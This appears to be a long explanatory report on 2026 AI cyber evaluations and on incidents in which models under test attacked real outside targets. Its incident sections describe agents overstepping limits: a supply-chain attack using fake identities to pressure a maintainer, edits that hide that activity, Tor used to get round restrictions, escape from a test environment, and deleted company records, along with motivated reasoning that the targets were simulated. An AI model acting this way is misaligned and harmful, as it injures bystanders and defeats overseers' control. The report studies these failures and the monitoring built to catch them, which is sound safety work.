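OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes tests of 2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. The tasks include the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that a novice would struggle with, but they measure how the model performs alone.

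The 2025 trial will still make the next one easier to interpret, because researchers now know roughly how often novices succeed without AI. At a completion rate of 6.6%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A smaller trial could instead use progress through the steps as its main outcome, if the researchers choose steps that require correct work and not just activity.

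In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial instead found a fivefold benefit from AI.

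## What happens to the meaning of a result when the tests get harder?

Harder tests make a success more worrying and a failure less reassuring. A model that failed a cyber security test in 2023 may have been unable to do a beginner's work. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest test but averaged 94% on a set of small network attack exercises from the testing firm Irregular.

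### How AISI's tests changed

AISI's first cyber tests were questions in a chat window. A correct answer shows only that the model knows something about an attack, whereas a capture-the-flag exercise requires the model to break into something.

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. The best models of 2023 managed apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. According to AISI, models began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years or more, in 2025. AISI also reported that no model could solve an expert-level capture-the-flag exercise before April 2025, but that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

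AISI was already working on the next stage before the first of those expert-level successes. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had been adapting public capture-the-flag exercises, which were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poorly represented the monitoring on a real network. The institute wanted tests closer to the attacks in its risk models, which describe how AI could lead to serious harm, so it began to build its own cyber ranges with several operating systems and realistic network layouts.

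In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and by May a newer checkpoint had completed both ranges AISI was using at the time. Ghanem had described putting defensive tools into ranges, but AISI acknowledged in 2026 that its ranges still lacked them. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy.

| Stage | What a success shows | What the stage leaves out |
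|---|---|---|
| Questions in a chat window | The model knows things an attacker would need to know | Doing any of the work |
| Single exercises | The model can find and exploit a weakness | Linking many steps across a network |
| Simulated networks, such as The Last Ones | The model can link the steps of an attack | Strong security controls and active defenders |
| Hardened network (Zero Energy) | The model can find a route that nobody planted | Defenders who respond to the attack |

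### Why easy tests stop telling strong models apart

On Irregular's small network attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. The gap could not have been larger, because Astra already had the maximum score. On Zero Energy, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 0%. An evaluator who had only the results from the small network exercises would have thought the two models nearly equal.

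Another weakness of ranges without defenders is that a clumsy attacker can get the same score as a stealthy one. Suppose one model triggers one alert per attack and another triggers 20, and each alert has a 10% chance of leading defenders to stop the attack. Both models would finish every attack on a range without defenders, but with defenders the first would finish 90% of its attacks and the second 12%.

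Irregular's results suggest that stealth has improved less than other skills. On exercises in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The much larger gap between them on Zero Energy may therefore be a poor guide to how they would compare on a well-monitored network. Liu and colleagues, who included defences in their range, found that AI systems predating Astra could alter their malicious code to get past protections on individual machines, but also left warning signs.

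Evaluators can sometimes update a saturated test instead of moving to a new stage. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The score may have been lower because the newer flaws were harder or because the model had learned about the older ones in training, and the two scores alone can't show which.

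A test can also be too hard to separate models. When Booz Allen planted a flaw in software, all the models it tested scored close to the maximum. When it used a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, all nine frontier models scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. One had correctly analysed the vulnerable component but still scored zero. Neither test separated the models, though the second is at least evidence of something they couldn't yet do under those conditions.

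AISI changed several things at once between The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed because of the stronger controls, the lack of a planted route, or both. One solution is to adjust the difficulty during testing. Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy test system, can make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. It can also change one component at a time, such as the prompt or the tools, and measure the effect.

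### Zero Energy

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security, quoting AISI's technical report, describes three "forests", or separately administered groups of accounts and computers, for corporate work, management and research. The defenses included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software to protect individual machines.

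Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but had no login details. It had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave the models no hints or internet access. It had not planted a route to the hash, so it didn't know of one that would work.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
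|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 74% to 100% for the newer Astra and 72% to 100% for the older one, so both were reliable on this network.

Several headlines said that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the test in five hours. That was its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost $168, which almost any attacker could still afford.

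The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, at least half of its runs would have failed. If the price per token was the same across runs, even the $50 run used about 22 million, so AISI's 2.5 million limit for time-horizon estimates would probably have stopped every run.

The Astra models attacked the hardened services by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. They combined what they learned on different systems and drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of greater autonomous problem-solving. The change of range may explain part of the difference, because a model has less need for original research when someone has planted a weakness.

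### Easier than a real network, and harder

A fault in the range's router helped the models by letting them fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services, and the servers that control accounts, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The 12 successes out of 12 are therefore a success rate for an attacker who is already partly inside, and they don't show how often the models would have got that far without the fault.

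The range had no defenders, one Windows protection was turned off, and its machines lacked any software fixes released in September 2026 or later.

Other features probably made the network harder to attack than a typical company's. It was small, with no real users who might make mistakes and no neglected old systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC thought it might be more secure than many live business networks. The network also lacked the cloud services that most organisations use to manage accounts, and it isn't clear whether this helped or hindered the models.

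The objective was also narrow. A model only had to obtain the administrator's password hash, and did not have to steal any data or remain hidden afterwards.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" partly because the models' new behaviour made it suspect that they could do more than it had observed. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI says there is currently no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will continue.

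Despite his caution about hardened organisations, Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. The lack of human defenders in Zero Energy is a good reason to doubt that Astra would beat a bank with a skilled security team, but not to doubt that it would beat a firm with nobody watching its network. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

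### How a caveat becomes the next test

AISI plans to remove the advantage that the router fault created. Mathur reported that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If a model succeeds from the inside but not from the outside, the outer defences will have stopped it. AISI also plans to test models from other companies.

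The caveat about defenders has been harder to remove. Despite Ghanem's criticism in 2025 and AISI's plan in April 2026 to add live incident response, Zero Energy had no one to respond to an attack. The two announced changes to the range don't add a response team either. A range with skilled defenders would be expensive to run, since they would have to perform about equally well in every run for the results to be comparable.

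### Are evaluators moving the goalposts?

A sceptic could complain that whenever a model passes a test, the evaluators explain why the result doesn't prove much and build a harder test. If they always do this, no result will ever be enough to show that a model is dangerous.

The usual reply is that evaluators use each stage to answer a different question. AISI used The Last Ones to test whether a model could link many steps into one attack, and Zero Energy to test whether it could also find its own route through strong controls. The answer to the first question still stands after the second test. AISI's claims about models have also become more serious. In April it reported an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December the simulated network was hardened and had no known route in.

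The order of events supports this reply. Ghanem described the shortcomings of capture-the-flag exercises before any model could solve the expert-level ones, and AISI pointed out the missing defences when it reported the first completion of The Last Ones. Evaluators are easier to accuse of making excuses if they first mention a limitation after a model has passed.

But the complaint is fair if someone changes the conditions for action. Suppose a developer promises to restrict a model once it can complete an attack on a company network. A model does so, and the developer then says that the network should have had defenders. That may be a sensible point about the evidence, but the developer has changed the condition after a model met it. A harder test is a problem only if people use it to delay a decision that an earlier result should have triggered.

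OpenAI and Anthropic made different release decisions about models that passed The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it, and AISI found its cyber capability similar to that of Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to restrict its most dangerous uses. Both decisions could be reasonable if the safeguards were good enough, but the test result didn't show whether they were.

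### Saying in advance what would count

OpenAI had defined its Critical level for cyber security before AISI published the Zero Energy results. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

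Zero Energy closely resembles the second. The models had only an objective, invented new techniques and took over a hardened network. OpenAI had already judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold, as thezvi noted in a review of the company's safety report, so AISI's result served as outside support for that decision. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports that the behaviour AISI saw supports OpenAI's assessment of both Astra models.

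A developer that defines a threshold before testing has fewer ways to excuse the results. OpenAI, for example, could not easily have argued afterward that novel attacks on hardened targets were acceptable. But people can still argue about the wording. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI used the word "hardened" for a network that the same model took over in every completed run. Both findings can be true because the targets were different, but people could dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold that doesn't define "hardened". A developer could avoid this by naming the test and the score, for example by promising to limit access if a model succeeds in any of ten attempts on a network with listed protections.

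AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The failed prediction is useful evidence that AISI's experts had underestimated the rate of progress. But unlike a decision rule, a prediction doesn't commit anyone to act if it turns out to be wrong.

Writing down the rule also shows whether a test can affect a decision. If a developer would release a model whatever the test result, the test is no use for that decision, though the result may still help the organisations that have to defend themselves.

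### How much warning each stage gave

The gaps between stages have shortened. About two years passed between the apprentice-level successes of 2023 and the first expert-level ones in 2025. About a year later, Mythos Preview was solving most of the expert-level exercises and had finished The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after that and later solved the much harder Zero Energy.

Zero Energy gave no early warning. AISI said it "was solved the first time we used it", so there were no earlier partial successes. On The Last Ones, by contrast, evaluators could watch the average number of completed steps rise before any model finished. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy help to date the jump in capability, but they could not have alerted anyone before the successes. A hard test gives early warning only if it is ready while the best models still fail it.

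Publication adds a further delay. AISI's results appeared about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The gap was about two weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian. OpenAI may have known the results before the public did, because AISI often tests models before launch.

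Trends can give warning when a single test doesn't. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of frontier models on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024, as Help Net Security reported. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for a fourfold increase | Growth in the five months it took to build Zero Energy |
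|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 16 months | 1.5 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 9.4 months | 2.1 times |

The revision matters to anyone who relies on a safety margin, such as an alert threshold below the dangerous level. If a developer sets the alert at a quarter of the dangerous time horizon, it has 16 months to respond under the earlier estimate and just over 9 under the later one. The faster rate also affects how AISI designs tests. The time horizon doubles while a range like Zero Energy is being built, so the designers have to plan for models much more capable than those available at the start.

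These estimates are rough. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance because AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly but has little trouble with others that people find hard. Two models above the line aren't enough to show whether progress has permanently sped up or jumped once. Later in the year, AISI said that progress had been faster than even its repeatedly raised forecasts.

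Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that recent models' performance is in line with long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. As an example, it cites a group of researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The Forum considers that forecast largely accurate. This is reasonable evidence that progress in coding was predictable, but AISI's cyber forecasts still turned out to be too low.

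The two views are partly compatible, since a steady improvement in a model's skills can produce a jump in its completion rate on a long attack. The change from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every run with the Astra models therefore doesn't prove that the underlying skills improved suddenly. But defenders get little warning from a steady trend unless someone can work out in advance when the attacks will start to succeed.

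Evaluators can't rely on developers' intentions for warning either, because a developer may produce a better hacking tool without planning to. AISI thinks that cyberattack capabilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

### The time before anyone can download it

AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, which ordinary users can't do. That restriction will matter much less once an open-weight model has similar abilities, because anyone can run a model with published weights on their own computers and train the refusals out of it. Defenders can therefore use the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones to prepare.

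In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the newer lag is roughly one doubling.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks. The description of the range matches The Last Ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reaches step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reaches step 11, and the leading American models average 28.5 steps. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so counting steps understates the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models.

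If the range was The Last Ones, an open-weight model first completed it only about three months after Mythos Preview did. But by then the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten. An open model may succeed once well before it becomes reliable, so the lag depends on whether a defender is worried about the first success or about reliable success. The first success matters more if the attacker can retry freely.

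Haigh puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models to have cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. AISI was more cautious in July, when it said it wasn't predicting from its measurements whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag could widen if those jumps depended on methods or computing power that open-weight developers lack.

If the NCSC's estimate holds, organisations have less time to prepare than the full lag, because the lag starts when a closed model is released, not when evaluators publish their results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early January and early March 2027. An organisation that first learned of the danger from AISI's report on 1 December would have one to three months to prepare.

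## What happened when models under test acted against real targets in 2026?

By the middle of 2026, models could attack simulated networks well enough that a mistake in setting up a test could endanger real ones. In July, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models under test had acted against people or organisations outside the test. The attempts in AISI's tests failed, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems.

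### The AISI incident of 25 to 28 July

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of those runs, an agent took at least one unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions over four days.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
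| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, acted outside the test in 21% of its runs, and Sol did so in 3%. These percentages are rough because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

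In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target will later install. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by researching the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and creating several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

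AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as is common in capability tests. No agent escaped, or tried to escape, the virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends.

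In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the permitted limits as the only way to solve the challenge. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

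People outside AISI did much to prevent harm. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it, despite pressure from the fake accounts. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects.

AISI says its tests exist to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took a similar view, telling The Indian Express that the actions had failed and that AISI had stopped them quickly. But AISI also says that in several cases the actions came close to succeeding, that the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

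The details support the second reading more strongly. AISI contained the incident within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The agent's use of Tor triggered the alert, so an agent that reached GitHub through an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The first reading is correct in that the test did reveal the behaviour, but AISI had set out to measure hacking skill and learned by accident how the models would treat bystanders.

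AISI also admitted that it had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A test set-up that is safe with a weak model can be dangerous with a stronger one.

### Two cases in which containment failed

OpenAI intended to keep its agents off the internet, but from 11 to 13 July, agents in one of its internal cyber evaluations exploited flaws in the test environment, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the breach first and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed only later that its agents were responsible (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company linked the breach to its agents on 20 July,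 a week after the attack, and then moved to contain them.

The Indian Express reported that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an undisclosed model that OpenAI has since taken offline. OpenAI said the agents had retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face, and that it had given them broader capabilities than usual because the exercise tested hacking skill.

Anthropic tested new models on capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models reached the internet without having to break out. As in AISI's test, the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic eventually identified four incidents.

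| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
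| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after finding them in a search of about 141,000 old transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found the fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident of similar severity.

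The internal research model showed the clearest restraint in these incidents. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and began its attack, but stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

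AISI took three days to discover what its agents were doing. OpenAI took about a week and needed an outside victim's disclosure, and Anthropic took about seven months in the slowest case. An evaluator who knows of no incidents therefore has little reason for confidence unless someone has searched the transcripts, and even a large search can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did. More incidents have since come to light. Help Net Security reports that the Australian prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

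### Did the models know the targets were real?

In both the AISI and the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its targets were part of a simulation. If that was an honest mistake, better isolation and clearer instructions would largely solve the problem. But if the model reached that conclusion because doing so allowed it to continue the task, its behaviour is evidence of a dangerous propensity.

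Anthropic at first favoured the innocent explanation, describing its incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic showed individual pieces of evidence from the transcript to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. In reruns with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

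*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied AISI's own incident in a similar way. An agent on a long job periodically summarises its work because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

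With about four added facts, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every sample. With a further section of instructions not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, but a human who uses such tools would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

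This is good evidence of what Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. However, both investigations rely heavily on what the model wrote, and nobody can fully verify that its writing reflects how it reached its decisions. Operators would also normally put limits in their instructions, where a model might take them more seriously than in a summary of earlier work.

The other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead with it much less often. Clearer rules would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

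Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulated test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model correctly says it is in a simulation. Their reason is that Mythos 5 also wrote "this is simulated" while attacking real people.

### From an incident to a rate

A single incident shows that a behaviour is possible, but it says little about how often the behaviour occurs, or whether the next model is better or worse. To find out, AISI built a simulation based on the July incident and similar cases. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how it worked:

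1. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, each a difficult hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets and an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident.
2. Most scenarios opened with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The researchers could therefore start the model late in a long job without running the whole job.
3. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented the response to every command, so nothing reached a real network.
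4. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, and recorded how far the model went, from looking into an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never completed it. Nobody had asked the models to attack outside projects. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

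The 29.2% rate comes from situations that AISI designed to produce this behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often Astra would attack a bystander in ordinary hacking tests, let alone in everyday use. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early testing, it carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). If every scenario counts equally, the rate in the other 90 was about 27%, so those ten had little effect on the overall figure. However, the researchers had guided the model that wrote all 100 scenarios towards situations likely to elicit the behaviour.

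When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to those ten scenarios, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. That 8% rate is still far too high to rely on instructions alone.

The test software may also account for part of the rate. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, the software sent its standard automatic reply, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission. A human operator could have refused. Still, Astra sometimes went ahead after noting that the reply was probably automated, and it often attacked without asking.

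Some runs ended while Astra was stuck trying to create a fake account, so a longer test might have produced a higher rate. But Astra often noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack, so it might behave better in a real setting. Its reasons weren't always sound. It once dismissed a file fingerprint as fake because it thought the fingerprint was 63 characters long, when it had the correct 64.

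AISI's finding seems to contradict OpenAI's tests, in which Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol. Both can be true if Astra behaves better in most situations but worse in the one AISI simulated. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to say that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

AISI later ran the simulation on eight models, and Anthropic built its own replica of the Mythos 5 breach.

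| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulation | Took severely harmful action in Anthropic's replica |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |

The new rates for Astra and Sol are close to the September ones, which suggests that the measurement is repeatable. Mythos 5 also ranks far above Sol in the simulation, as it did in the real incident. But the two replicas agree only on which model is worst. Anthropic's rate is about 30 times AISI's for Opus 5 and about 100 times for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's replica imitated one task with no solution inside the permitted limits, whereas AISI averaged over many scenarios, so either rate could be a poor predictor of behavior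 in a different situation.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 0%, but the two results mean different things. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, as did the reasoning of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's result is therefore closer to a failed attempt than to restraint, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might succeed. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rates rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then Astra.

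AISI can't tell how much of Opus 5.5's improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

A simulation built from an incident can only reveal behaviour similar to what evaluators have already seen. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of the Mythos 5 breach, partly because the company had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. AISI considers detecting new kinds of failure an urgent unsolved problem.

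### What the testers changed

AISI has started building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges and now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It has also started introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and checks that the intended solution to a task works. It is auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. On 1 October, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on its recent security changes and remaining work.

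AISI ran its later Zero Energy tests offline, as Mathur notes, so the router fault in those tests gave the models no way to reach outsiders. Offline tests are somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools.

OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by a model as a separate danger from misuse by people. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that models with Astra's cyber abilities need safeguards against both dangers, during development as well as before release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new restrictions include stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools.

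Anthropic paused the affected evaluations and has since hardened its test environments. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour. A second set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 breach because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. These checks used incidents Anthropic already knew about, so they don't show how well the monitors would handle a new kind of attack.

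Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. This is plausible, because in those cases the connection was open from the start. But OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, so developers also have to test whether the model can break out.

AISI and Anthropic have arranged for METR to review their incidents independently. Anthropic's agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The British government announced in October that it would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government also asked AISI, the NCSC and the ministry responsible for digital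 policy to work out how to contain AI agents that get out of control.

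## Is an unsafe act that was contained a warning or a reassurance?

When an unsafe act is contained, the attempt suggests that the model is more willing to do harm than evaluators had thought, while its failure suggests that the barriers work. People drew both conclusions from AISI's July incident, in which agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on what people expected before the test and why the attempts failed. Research on near misses suggests that people tend to feel reassured even when only luck prevented a disaster.

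### How people judge a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, partly by chance, did not. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In the paper's first study, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure. Managers who are judged this way have little reason to change a decision that nearly caused a failure.

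Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do next. In one, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose a riskier option.

That choice could be rational. Someone who doesn't know how dangerous a type of storm is can reasonably worry less each time one passes without damage. But if they already know the odds, a lucky escape gives them no new information, just as one roll of a die doesn't change the odds for the next. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were revising the odds in this way, and concluded that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. An evaluator might therefore record an accurate estimate of the danger after a contained incident and still approve a riskier test.

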